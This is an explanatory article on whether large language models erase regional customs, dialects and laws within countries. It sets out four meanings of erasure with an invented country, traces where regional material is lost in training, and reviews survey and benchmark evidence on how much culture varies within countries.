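# Do language models erase regional and dialect variation within countries?

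## What regional variation is and what erasing it would mean

Regional variation is the difference in customs, food, speech and law between parts of one country. It matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people use them to write letters, plan meals and look up rules in places where the right answer depends on the region. Most research on how these models handle culture treats each country as a single culture. For example, it checks whether a model gives Indian answers for India, but not whether those answers fit Tamil Nadu as well as Delhi. Some researchers now argue that models erase the differences within countries. "Erase" can mean at least four things, and a model can do any one of them without the other three.

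### Regions, dialects and standard varieties

A region can be a state, a province, a county or a group of states, so long as it has customs, speech or law of its own. Customs are the easiest to picture. When Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, asked people across India for the most common gift to new parents, those in the South named bangles, those in the North jewellery, and those in the East and West clothes. Food works the same way: barbecue in central Texas usually means beef brisket, and in eastern North Carolina it means pork with vinegar. As for law, an eighteen-year-old can buy beer in Quebec but has to wait a year in Ontario next door. And for speech there is the title that Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) gave their paper, *Versteasch du mi?* That is "Do you understand me?" in the German of South Tyrol, an Italian province. A schoolbook would print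 *Verstehst du mich?*

Law differs from the other kinds of regional variation because it has an exact border and a text to look up. A custom has neither, so researchers have to decide when a region "has" one. Madhusudan and colleagues put each question to five people per region and accepted an answer only when at least four of them agreed in substance. An answer that passes this kind of test is a consensus answer. If fewer than four agreed, the region has no recorded answer to that question. Grouping people by region is therefore also a simplification, though a milder one than grouping them by country. The South of India, for example, contains several states and several major languages.

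A dialect is a variety of a language tied to a region or a social group, with its own grammar, words and sounds. African American English, for example, has a construction that linguists call habitual *be*. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "He be driving", which means that he drives regularly. "He is driving" doesn't mean that, so the form follows a rule and isn't a mistake. Some dialects are tied more to a group than to a place. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) describes Straattaal, which developed among young people in Dutch cities. It uses words such as *doekoe* (money) and borrows from Sranan, Papiamento, English and the languages of Moroccan families.

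The standard variety is the form of a language taught in school and used in official writing. Platzgummer and colleagues list the features linguists use to identify one: it is shared across regions, people regard it as the best form, grammars and dictionaries fix its norms, and institutions enforce them. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, describes standard dialects as those of the majority, while Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, regard the standard as an abstraction that no community speaks. Both attribute its privileges to institutions and powerful speakers, not to better grammar. Smith and colleagues call the common belief that the standard is better or more complex than other varieties "standard language ideology". Linguists reject that belief because every variety can express what its speakers need.

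### Four meanings of "erase"

An invented country, Belmere, makes the four meanings easier to keep apart. Sixty per cent of its people live in one region, the Coast, and the rest live in the other, the Uplands. Coast couples marry at the harbour and serve fish soup. Upland couples marry in an orchard, and most serve dumplings. Uplanders speak a dialect, but schools in both regions teach the standard variety, which is close to Coast speech.

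A model has a knowledge gap if it gives wrong answers about a region even when the user names the region. For example, it might answer "roast goose" when asked what Upland couples serve at their weddings, when the correct answer is dumplings. The same model may have no other fault. It may prompt users to name a region when they haven't, and its replies may vary as much as real people's when a pollster has it answer survey questions as a hundred different Belmerians. If nobody in the Uplands uses it to plan a wedding, it also won't change what couples there serve.

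Now suppose the model describes both weddings correctly on request, but the prompt "Plan a wedding in Belmere" always produces a plan with a harbour and a pot of soup. A default is the region, law or variety that the model assumes when the user names none. Nothing in the plan is false as a description of a Belmere wedding. An Uplander who adds the word "Upland" gets the orchard, and many will learn to add it. A legal default is more dangerous, because someone who has never heard that the two regions have different tenancy rules has no reason to name one and may act on the wrong rule. With language, some default is unavoidable, since every reply has to be in one variety or another. Smith and colleagues criticize the use of the standard as a default, but grant that automatically imitating a user's dialect also risks caricature.

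Flattening means that the model's answers for different people or groups vary less than those people's own answers do. Suppose that of a hundred Upland couples, seventy serve dumplings and thirty have switched to fish soup. The model correctly reports dumplings as the usual dish, and it asks for a region when none is given. But when it answers as each of the hundred couples in turn, it gives dumplings every time. This leaves out the thirty couples who serve fish soup, even though the model's general statements about the Uplands were correct. Flattening can also happen between regions, when Coasters and Uplanders disagree and the model gives both the same reply. Such cases overlap with knowledge gaps, because the shared reply is also wrong for the Uplands.

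Displacement occurs when people's own writing, speech or practice, as opposed to the model's answers, becomes less varied because they use models. Even a good model can cause it. Uplanders used to write their wedding invitations in dialect, partly because writing in the standard variety took effort. The model can write in either and prompts them to choose. Since a polished standard invitation now takes no effort and their Coast cousins can read it, couples choose that, and after some years dialect invitations are gone. A model that strongly defaults to the standard variety could speed this up. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes such a loop, in which output that already favours common patterns shapes how users write, and their writing then carries those patterns into general use.

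Each meaning calls for a different test. Madhusudan and colleagues separate the first two by changing one phrase. Asking "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" can reveal a knowledge gap. Asking the same question without "In South India", and offering answers that each belong to some region, can reveal a default. To find flattening, researchers need to compare many simulated people with many real ones. Displacement doesn't show up in model output, so researchers have to compare what people wrote before and after they had a model, or compare the writing of people who use one with that of people who don't.

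Other writers define erasure differently. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, 2025) distinguishes omission, where a culture does not appear, from simplification, where it appears in reduced form. In an older sense from linguistics, which Smith and colleagues explain, erasure means overlooking facts that do not fit one's beliefs about a language, as when people call African American English "broken" and ignore its consistent grammar. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) finds existing definitions either too broad to measure or too closely fitted to one setting, and proposes a more exact one. On their account, erasure occurs when an output that people expect to reflect the relevant knowledge gives something less emphasis than a better alternative would. An alternative is better if it does less to repeat an unjust or otherwise undesirable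 pattern. Their example is a news summary that reads "He then died in an officer-involved shooting", where the better alternative is "police officers shot and killed him".

Under this definition, judging the default in Belmere requires knowing the country's history. If Coast officials spent a century calling Upland customs backward, a model that puts a harbour in every wedding plan continues that pattern. Without such a history, the plans may be incomplete without being an erasure in this sense. It is also unclear what the model should do instead. It could ask which region the user means, describe both weddings, or pick one at random, either in proportion to population or with equal odds, and people might well disagree about which odds are fair. Liu and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier measure, which compared a country's share of the world's English speakers with how readily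 a model completes "I am from" with that country's name. They see no clear reason why the two should match. Their own analysis covers only model outputs, but they accept that erasure can also lie in the choice of training data or in the effects on users, so displacement could count too.

### How a chat model is made, and where regional material drops out

*Olmo 3* (2025), by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example of how models are trained because it came with the data and intermediate versions for every stage of a model family. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of text, most of it from the web. Shorter rounds follow on material chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and on long documents. The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet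 converse well. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example prompts with example answers. In preference tuning, it is given two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and training makes the preferred one more likely. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as rewarding answers that pass a fixed rule-based check.

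Regional material can be missing before any of this begins, because little of it exists to collect. Platzgummer and colleagues estimate that South Tyrolean dialect is the main everyday medium of about 300,000 people, but its speakers use it for talk and informal messages, and it has no official spelling. Cataloguing adds to the problem, because large text collections sort their holdings by international language codes and a variety without its own code gets filed under a larger one.

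Developers then filter the text that does reach the web, discarding most of what they download. *AboutMe* (2024) describes the usual tools. One program estimates whether a page is in the wanted language. Others apply simple rules or score a page by its similarity to a reference collection that the developers consider high in quality. Deas and colleagues name Wikipedia as a typical reference and add two more filters, lists of blocked words and programs that score text for offensiveness. An Upland grandmother's account of her wedding, written in dialect with her own spelling, could fail at several of these points. If it does, the details about the orchard and the dumplings are lost too, though the same account in the standard variety might have passed. A filter that checks only language can therefore cause a knowledge gap about customs.

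Later stages of training mostly affect the model's defaults. If the example answers in supervised fine-tuning are all in the standard variety, the model learns to reply in it however the question is worded. If the sample wedding is always on the Coast, the model can learn to set weddings there too. Preference tuning adds the tastes of the raters, the people who choose between answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers often train a second program, a reward model, to imitate the raters' choices, then use its scores to train the chat model. Other methods learn from the choices directly. With either method, the raters are often unlike the users. A rater from the Coast may mark down the orchard wedding merely because it looks odd. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) calls this preference for familiar text "typicality bias", which works against variety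 of every kind and could therefore add to flattening.

Variation can be lost at each of these points, and how much is lost at each has to be measured. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks dialect through the stages after pretraining.

### Aligning a model to a country

Developers and researchers have tried to make models less American, or less Western, through country-level cultural alignment, which means training or prompting a model so that its answers match those typical of a country's population. The target answers usually come from the World Values Survey, an international survey about religion, family, trust, politics and similar topics. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) reports that the survey covers 66 countries and captures the mainstream views of a country, not all of them. To compare a model with the people surveyed, researchers use persona prompts,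 which instruct the model to answer as a person with stated traits. The prompts in *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) state country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

They then compute two scores. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer for a persona and the corresponding human's answer. Diversity is the average *dis*similarity between the model's answers for personas from different countries. For questions with unordered options, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. For questions with *n* ordered options, answers *a* and *b* have a similarity of 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*n* − 1), so neighbouring answers on a four-point scale have a similarity of two thirds.

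Belmere shows why one score is not enough. Suppose 60 per cent of Belmerians think that parents should pay for a wedding and 40 per cent think that the couple should. A model that answers "parents" for everybody agrees with 60 per cent of them. A model that ignores the personas and answers at random in the right proportions agrees with only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although its answers as a set look far more like the country's. Alignment alone therefore favours the flattened model. To beat both, a model has to predict each persona's answer from the stated traits, and region may be one of the traits that helps.

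A model can learn little about regional variation within India from the survey data in *ACE-Align* (2026). After cleaning, the data contain 1,692 respondents for India, or 47 for each of the country's 28 states and 8 union territories if spread evenly.

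## The main positions

Researchers who ask whether language models erase regional differences often study different things. Madhusudan and colleagues study gifts and festivals in India, cross-cultural psychologists study values such as trust across whole nations, and sociolinguists study who gets to decide whether a sentence is correct. This work has produced five positions, and some people hold more than one.

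### Models erase regional variation

Madhusudan and colleagues make the most direct case that language models erase regional variation. They argue that a model's training text covers some regions of a country more than others, so when a prompt names only the country, the most likely answer comes from the region with the most text. The user then gets one region's custom presented as the whole country's. The models they tested favoured northern and central India in this way. *DIWALI* (2025) reports a similar skew between states when models adapt texts for Indian readers.

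For India they name three causes. Hindi, spoken mainly in northern and central states, has billions of tokens in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, while Assamese, Odia and Kannada have a tenth to a hundredth as many. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, break words in the languages with less text into fragments with little meaning, so a model learns less from the text that exists. Hindi films and other Hindi media also dominate the picture of India at home and abroad. They cite earlier measurements for the first two causes and offer the third as plausible.

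"Most common" here means most common in the training text, not among the people. If Uplanders had written most of the web pages about Belmere, a model would put the wedding in an orchard, even though most Belmerians live on the Coast. The model's answers can still vary. If 60 per cent of the weddings in its training text have fish soup, it could still include dumplings in four out of ten wedding plans. But raters who prefer the typical answer, or settings that always pick the most likely word, can make fish soup appear in nearly every plan.

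Madhusudan and colleagues grant that more data has worked for knowledge that is the same everywhere, such as the fact that dropped objects fall. But a question about gifts for new parents has several right answers in India, and more text doesn't tell a model which one the user needs.

Smith and colleagues argue that dialect text is scarce because institutions decide which languages to digitize and which pages to discard, and those decisions follow an old ranking of language varieties. Speakers who get worse answers in their own variety then have a reason to type in the standard one, which adds to the stigma on theirs. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, traces the same preference for standard varieties into later training. Companies tell raters to reward correctness and consistency, so a rater in Lagos may mark down a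 sentence that she would write herself. Ugwuanyi studies national varieties such as Nigerian English, but the same mechanism could affect dialects within a country.

However, Ugwuanyi uses the linguist Christian Mair's idea of a "standardisation paradox", in which English becomes more uniform and more varied at once, because models that favour the standard also train on forum posts and video transcripts that contain many other varieties of English. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) found that models often overstated the consensus within a country, but in other cases failed to form a coherent consensus at all. The study analysed World Values Survey data from ten countries using cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that infers from people's agreement with one another whether they share a single set of answers.

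### The knowledge is there, and context draws it out

When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers "orange". When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answers "green", which is right, since most Japanese pumpkins are green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, use this example to argue that models often have knowledge they seem to lack but fail to use it. A model that didn't know about Japanese pumpkins couldn't have given the second answer. If a few words of context correct an answer, the error comes from what the model assumes without them.

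Veselovsky and colleagues call the difference in performance with and without context about a user's location the explicit–implicit localization gap. It appeared across most of the models and languages they tested, and it seemed smaller in larger models. A sentence such as "I live in Turkey" closes much of the gap, and so does a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency. On this view, developers should spend less effort on teaching models about places and more on getting them to infer where a user is. Veselovsky and colleagues also made a model's answers more local by adjusting its internal activations, without adding words to the prompt.

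They also criticize how models are tested. Researchers who test a model in another language without naming a place see it fail and may wrongly conclude that it lacks the knowledge. Always naming the place shows what the model can do, but not what an ordinary user will get from it.

Veselovsky and colleagues compared countries, however, and didn't test whether the argument extends to regions. Their main test questions offered one American answer and one local answer, so "I live in Turkey" had to move the model away from the American one. "I live in eastern Turkey" would have to move it from one Turkish answer to another, and the web may contain much less about how those answers differ.

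### Aligning a model to a country makes the loss worse

Zhang and colleagues criticise the alignment score because a model can raise it by giving everyone the majority answer. Training for a higher score therefore pushes the model towards that answer. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning made six models better aligned and much less diverse.

Their diversity score compares people from different countries, so the argument applies to regions only if the national majority reflects the largest region. Suppose 80 per cent of Coasters but only 20 per cent of Uplanders think a newly married couple should live near the groom's parents. Nationally that makes 56 per cent (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). A model given only the information that someone is Belmerian will be right most often if it always answers "near the groom's parents". That answer matches the view of four Coasters in five and one Uplander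 in five.

A model that is also given the person's region, and was trained on enough people from each, scores higher by giving the two regions opposite answers. It then agrees with 80 per cent of people in both. So using regional knowledge doesn't lower the score. The harm comes from leaving the region out of the prompt, or from training on too few people per region for the model to learn how the regions differ. Zhang and colleagues included the region in their prompts but trained on only 20 respondents per country.

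Smith and colleagues apply a political version of the argument to "sovereign AI", their term for states building their own systems to depend less on foreign companies. India's BharatGen, which supports several Indian languages, is one example. Such a project can reduce the dominance of English while leaving officials to decide which Indian languages come first and which variety of each counts as correct. Sociolinguists have seen similar hierarchies recur within the lower-ranked group. In Mexico, people have long contrasted modern, urban Spanish speakers with backward, rural speakers of the indigenous language Nahuatl, and Nahuatl speakers have come to draw the same contrast among themselves. A Belmerian national model could likewise replace American English with Coast speech as the standard imposed on Uplanders. Smith and colleagues present this as a risk of such projects and have not measured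 it.

### The country is a sound place to start

The fullest defence of the concept of national culture comes from cross-cultural psychology. BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* quotes a definition from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede and two co-authors, in which culture is "the collective programming of the mind" that sets one group apart from another. If culture belongs to groups by definition, one Indian who dislikes weddings doesn't disprove the existence of an Indian culture, just as one warm day doesn't disprove that a climate is cold.

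In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue that nationality accounts for most of the differences in values between towns and regions around the world once individual differences are averaged out, and that ethnic, linguistic and religious groups add very little. Averaging over many people cancels the accidental differences between them and leaves what they share. The authors compare a nation to a gravitational field, in which subcultures are subject to other forces but stay in orbit around the national centre.

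In 2012, Hofstede and Michael Minkov proposed a test of whether national culture matters, which van Pinxteren describes in *National Culture and Africa Revisited* (2019). A program groups regions by the similarity of their survey answers. If national culture matters, regions of the same country should end up together, and in Minkov and Hofstede's data 58 of 64 African regions did. Van Pinxteren accepts the logic but doubts that regions are the right units, because if two peoples live in the same proportions in each region of a country, the regional averages will match however much the two peoples differ. When he used a different survey and grouped ethnolinguistic groups instead of administrative regions, only about two thirds clustered by country.

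There is also a practical case for treating the country as the unit. Surveys sample by country, and national governments set much of the law and schooling. A Punjabi and a Tamil who ask when to file an income tax return need the same Indian date, not the American one. Models still fall short even at the country level. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tested several models, including GPT-4, on nine countries and found none equally informed about all of them. For language, Smith and colleagues report the traditional argument that a common standard helps people understand one another, deal with the state and get an education. They reply that these benefits have never reached everyone equally, and that a single norm is less necessary for software that can translate than for a school or a ministry.

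### Finer categories bring stereotypes of their own

Replacing "Indian" with "South Indian" still groups together people with different customs. Madhusudan and colleagues concede this about their own work, noting that customs also differ by religion, caste and gender, and between town and country. They say they don't want to replace one form of stereotyping with another. A label can also make a model exaggerate. Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming the user's country made their models' stories more stereotyped and more like one another. Ugwuanyi reports that when the linguist Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT-4 to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English, the result drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, a different variety.

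Communities also have their own norms about who may use their dialect and when. A chatbot belongs to no community, so it cannot use a dialect to show membership as a speaker can. Smith and colleagues describe a "Gen Z Translator" for ChatGPT that often presents African American English as youth slang without naming its origin. They also worry about impostors, such as the Russian misinformation accounts that posed as Black people online. Yet a model that writes only the standard variety serves dialect speakers less well and helps push their speech out of use. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behaviour is right and that dialect speakers should have much more say in the choice.

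Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety of English they wanted a language model to use in seven situations, including help at work, customer service, email and text messages. For each situation, participants could choose always mainstream American English, always African American English, automatic matching of the user's variety, a switch the user controls, or no preference. Mainstream English and the switch drew the most support overall. Participants preferred mainstream English for email and were more open to automatic matching in text messages.

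A further 228 Black Americans judged continuations of interviews and Twitter posts without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral, and the researchers had first shown them examples of real African American English. The judges found more features of the dialect in GPT-4o mini's interview continuations than in the real transcripts (1.18 against 0.18 on a scale from −2 to 2). Most of the output didn't strike them as mocking, but Llama's continuations of the Twitter posts seemed slightly mocking. One judge strongly agreed that a Mixtral passage, which spelled "was" as "wuz" and "my" as "mah", was mocking.

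Sandoval and colleagues think the benefits of offering the dialect outweigh these risks, as long as users can choose it. Their survey therefore counts equally against automatically imitating the dialect in formal settings and against a model that can write only the standard variety.

### What fits together, and what doesn't

Many of these claims can be true at once because they concern different things. Akaliyski and colleagues use questions about values, while Madhusudan and colleagues ask about gifts, food and festivals. Indians from different regions could share an attitude to family and still bring different presents to new parents. Clustering also shows only that a country's regions resemble one another more than they resemble foreign ones, so regions that cluster together could still differ in customs such as the food served at weddings.

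Researchers who study national cultures also study differences within countries. Van Pinxteren mentions a study by Hofstede and others that found five regional clusters of Brazilian states. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* takes a measure of individualism from the Minkov–Hofstede framework and finds a similar measure across 60 Russian regions, with similar sources, such as differences in wealth. A developer can therefore start with the country, so that a model doesn't give Indians American answers, without training it towards the average Indian. Someone who blames defaults can also agree with Madhusudan and colleagues that those defaults are unfair.

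The disagreements that remain turn largely on facts:

- How much do customs and values differ within countries, compared with the differences between them? If regions add little to what nationality already explains, country-level models lose little. The answer may not be the same for food as for trust.
- When a user names a region, does the model get its customs right? If it does, better defaults would fix most of the problem. If it doesn't, the model has a knowledge gap that no amount of context will close. It also matters which region the model assumes when the user names none.
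- Do recipes and local law follow the same pattern as other customs?
- Do models understand dialects as well as the standard variety, and do they judge the speakers fairly? Do those speakers want replies in dialect?
- Does aligning a model to a country shrink the differences between that country's regions, or only those between countries? Does training that includes enough people from each region avoid the loss?
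- Does people's own writing and speech become less varied when they use models?
- Can researchers collect enough from smaller communities to describe them without turning them into caricatures?

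## How much culture varies within countries

Surveys of values find more variation within countries than between them. This alone doesn't justify replacing countries with regions, because even people who live on the same street can disagree. To find out whether regions matter, researchers have to separate differences between regions from differences between individuals in the same region.

### Three levels of variation

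Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. To compute it, take each number's distance from the average, square it, and average the squares. When people live in regions and regions belong to countries, the total variance splits exactly into three parts:

total variance = V(country) + V(region) + V(individual)

V(country) is the average squared distance between a country's average and the overall average. V(region) is the same for a region's average and its country's average, and V(individual) for a person's answer and their region's average. Every person counts once, so bigger regions weigh more. Each level's share is its own part divided by the total:

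- share between countries = V(country) / total variance
- share between regions = V(region) / total variance
- share between individuals = V(individual) / total variance

Suppose a pollster asks ten people in each of four regions to rate, from 0 to 20, how important it is for children to obey their parents. In Belmere, the average is 7 on the Coast and 9 in the Uplands. In neighbouring Tarn, it is 11 in the north and 13 in the south. In every region, three people answer five points below the regional average, four match it, and three answer five points above it.

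Belmere's average is then 8, Tarn's is 12 and the overall average is 10. Each country is 2 points from the overall average, so V(country) is 2² = 4. Each region is 1 point from its country's average, so V(region) is 1. Six people in ten are 5 points from their region's average, so V(individual) is 0.6 × 25 = 15. The total is 20, of which countries account for 20 per cent, regions 5 per cent and individuals 75 per cent.

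Suppose that on a second question everyone in a region gives the same answer: 4 on the Coast, 12 in the Uplands, 8 in northern Tarn and 16 in southern Tarn. The national averages are still 8 and 12, so V(country) is still 4. But each region is 4 points from its country's average, so V(region) is 16. V(individual) is zero because people in the same region don't differ. Countries still account for 20 per cent of the variation, but regions account for the other 80.

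On both questions, 80 per cent of the variance is within countries. If a model predicts the national average for every person, its average squared error is 16 on each. Giving it each person's region reduces that error to 15 on the first question and to zero on the second. So a large share of variance within countries doesn't by itself show that regions are the right unit.

### How much of the variation in values lies between countries

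Critics of the idea of national culture often cite an estimate that about 80 per cent of the variation in cultural values is within countries. The estimate comes from a 2016 paper by Taras, Steel and Kirkman. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's four dimensions of values: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, "masculinity" (a preference for competition and success over care and quality of life) and discomfort with uncertainty. Differences between countries accounted for 16 to 21 per cent of the variance, depending on the dimension, and differences within countries accounted for the other 79 to 84 per cent.

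Those percentages describe differences between sample averages, such as the average for the students or managers in one study, not between individuals. Averaging cancels much of the disagreement between individuals, so it probably raises the country share. Taras and colleagues point out that in Hofstede's own survey, country accounted for only 4.2 per cent of the variance in people's responses. They also merged countries where data were thin, treating the Arab states, for example, as one unit. Differences among those states therefore counted as internal, which lowers the country share.

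They didn't split the variance within countries by region, but they doubt that regions would help. A unit can stand in for a culture only if the people inside it are alike and differ from people in other units. Dividing a country into smaller units helps with the first condition, but many of those units will then resemble each other. They suggest that even within one office building, the basement mailroom may have a different culture from the executive suite.

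They would rather group people by wealth or occupation. Seven occupational groups accounted for about half of the variance in attitudes to unequal power, much more than 32 countries and groups of countries did. On their account, a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. For masculinity, though, country accounted for more of the variance (18.5 per cent) than occupation did (12.8 per cent).

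The share of variance that country accounts for depends at least as much on the topic as on the method. *Progressing Discourse from “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) used individuals' answers, mainly from 87,882 people in 59 countries in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. On average, country accounted for 31 per cent of the variance in answers about sexuality and 26 per cent for religion, but 13 per cent for the economy and 9 per cent for science and technology. The share was below half for every topic.

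Palikot and colleagues repeated the analysis with 791 regions and with 3,524 towns, villages and other residential areas, and the same topics tended to vary most and least. People in the same region are also in the same country, so a share computed for regions alone includes the differences between countries. The similar results therefore don't show that regions matter as much as countries. On the first Belmere question, the regional share would be 25 per cent, but only 5 percentage points of that would come from differences between regions of the same country.

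People disagree little about some values, either within or between countries. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how much people agree on which values matter most. They used three datasets: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries. Each dataset covered more than 40,000 people and used a different measure of values.

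Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement about values across countries. People everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, competence and close relations with others. Only conformity values showed a pattern that fits the idea of culture as a set of shared meanings. The researchers also ruled out two possible sources of survey bias. People may rate themselves against their neighbours, which hides national differences, or they may use the scale differently, for example by always picking high numbers.

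When nearly everyone in a country agrees on a question, its regions can't differ much. So a model that gives Tamils and Punjabis the same answer about the importance of competence may be right.

### Whether regions of one country resemble each other

Akaliyski and colleagues find that nations account for most of the differences between towns and regions. This finding and that of Taras and colleagues seem to conflict, but they can both be right because they describe shares of different totals, as the first Belmere question shows. Averaging within each region removes V(individual), which leaves 4 for countries and 1 for regions. Countries then account for 80 per cent of the variance between regional averages, although they account for only 20 per cent of the variance between people.

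On the second Belmere question, countries still account for 20 per cent of the variation after averaging. The finding by Akaliyski and colleagues is therefore evidence that, for the values they studied, real countries are more like the first question. If countries account for most of the variation between regional averages, V(region) must be smaller than V(country). If the same is true of answers about religion, where country accounts for 26 per cent of the variation, then regions add less than another 26 per cent and individuals account for more than 48 per cent. This bound is rough because it combines two studies that use different questions.

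The test in which 58 of 64 African regions clustered by country comes from *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (Minkov and Hofstede, 2012). According to van Pinxteren, Minkov and Hofstede averaged the answers to 26 questions, several about what children should learn, within each of 299 regions in 28 countries across Asia, Africa, Latin America and the English-speaking world. They measured how similar two regions were by correlating their average answers.

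Palikot and colleagues found that country accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variance in people's answers about children's qualities. Regions can still cluster by country on such questions, because averaging cancels out individual differences and leaves small but consistent national ones. But the clustering relies on correlation, which compares the pattern of high and low answers, so two regions can group together even if one gives higher ratings throughout. Minkov and Hofstede also chose their 26 questions by trial and error, and another set might have separated nations less neatly.

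How a country is divided into regions also affects the result. Van Pinxteren points out that the test used twelve regions for Rwanda, which is small and homogeneous, and five for Ethiopia, which is large and diverse. His own figure of two thirds for ethnolinguistic groups is an average over very different cases. All nine groups in Botswana were in one cluster, while Uganda's 14 were spread over nine clusters and Zambia's four were each in a different one. The Ewe of Ghana grouped with other Ghanaians, but the Ewe of Togo grouped with the Adja and Fon of Benin as well as with other Togolese.

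*Economic Development and Modernization in Africa Homogenize National Cultures* (Minkov, Kaasa and Welzel, 2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, also using Afrobarometer data. Of 85 ethnolinguistic groups in 25 countries, only three fell outside their national cluster, and no ethnic group living on both sides of a border formed its own cluster.

The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Minkov and colleagues used questions about gender equality, homophobia, xenophobia, obedience to authority and the role of religion. Van Pinxteren used questions largely about government, including how well the president was doing. Two groups with the same values may well disagree about a president who comes from one of them.

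Sample size may explain some of the rest. Van Pinxteren accepted groups with as few as 50 respondents, whereas Minkov and colleagues required 100. If V(individual) is 15, as on the first Belmere question, chance adds a variance of 15 / 50 = 0.3 to the average of a group of 50, and 0.15 to the average of a group of 100. Since V(region) was only 1 on that question, errors of this size could move some small groups into the wrong cluster.

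Minkov and colleagues also found that groups within a country were culturally closer in countries with higher income per person (a correlation of −0.54). They conclude that economic development makes national cultures more uniform. This is plausible, since schools, roads and broadcasters bring people into contact, but a correlation across countries can't show that any one country became more uniform as it grew richer.

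### Values and practices

All of this evidence concerns values and attitudes. None of it measures what people cook, how they celebrate or how they speak, which many complaints about language models are about. Taras and colleagues say that what their two lawyers share would not extend to language, tastes in food or traditions. They allow that country may be the best unit for such things, but they measured none of them.

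We might expect practices to differ more by region than values do. A dialect is of little use unless the neighbours speak it, a festival needs a common date, and a traditional dish depends on what grew nearby. This makes people within a region alike, while regions can still differ from each other, as on the second Belmere question. Someone can think children should obey their parents, however, whether or not the neighbours agree. The regional gifts for new parents that Madhusudan and colleagues recorded in India are consistent with this explanation.

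However, their method makes that pattern more likely. They kept only consensus answers, which removes a question for any region whose people disagree on it. A benchmark built this way keeps V(individual) low by design and can't show how much of the variation in Indian customs is regional. To find out, researchers would have to keep the disputed questions, survey more people in each region, and ask the same people about both values and practices.

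### What this means for aligning models to countries

For values, the evidence supports starting with the country. Regions seem to add less information than countries do, and a developer who has only a national survey probably captures most of what regional averages would show. But a national survey is a much worse guide to individuals. On the first Belmere question, a model that gives everyone the national average leaves out a variance of 16, and giving each region its own average recovers only 1 of that 16.

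Zhang and colleagues warn that alignment makes a model's answers less varied. On questions of value, the lost variation is probably mostly disagreement between individuals, including those in the same region. Aligning a model to regions instead of countries would not restore much of this variation. Aligning it to occupations and social classes might restore more, if the results of Taras and colleagues carry over from samples to individuals.

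But a regional difference can matter even when region accounts for a small share of the variance. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of Coasters and 20 per cent of Uplanders think a newly married couple should live near the groom's parents. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the same formula gives region only 35 per cent of the variance within Belmere, even though the two majorities disagree. If the figures were 60 and 40 per cent, region would account for about 4 per cent, yet a model that always gave the national majority's answer would still contradict most Uplanders. In this second case, a person's region is a poor guide to that person's opinion, but the model still needs to take region into account when a user asks what most Uplanders think.

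Starting with the country is harder to justify for customs, food and speech. If most people in one region share a practice and most people in the next region have a different one, a single national answer is wrong for most people in at least one of them. Surveys of values don't measure how common such regional differences are.

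## Regional customs: what models know and which region they assume

The most direct evidence about customs comes from benchmarks, which are sets of questions with fixed answers. Three recent ones cover the regions of India, the regions of France and the counties of the United States. Models score from 2 to 95 per cent on them, but much of that spread comes from differences in the questions and the marking.

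### How regional are Indian customs?

Madhusudan and colleagues built the Indian benchmark, INDICA, around eight areas of everyday life, including festivals, clothing, money and traffic. They wrote 611 questions with help from GPT-4 and recruited 25 people online, five each from North, South, East, West and Central India. The participants had spent most of their lives in their region, and each answered every question. They kept the 515 questions on which at least one region reached consensus, meaning that four of its five participants agreed. Counting each region's consensus answers separately, the benchmark contains 1,630 question-answer pairs.

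Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mostly regional, because all five regions gave the same answer to only 39.4 per cent of questions. That figure is 52 of the 132 questions that had a consensus answer within each region, and it excludes the other 383 questions.

Requiring all five regions to match is a strict test. If four regions share a custom and the fifth differs, the question counts as regional, even though six of the ten pairs of regions agree. Madhusudan and colleagues also compared regions two at a time. Where both regions had a consensus answer, the answers matched in 60.1 per cent (South and East) to 68.3 per cent (North and Central) of cases.

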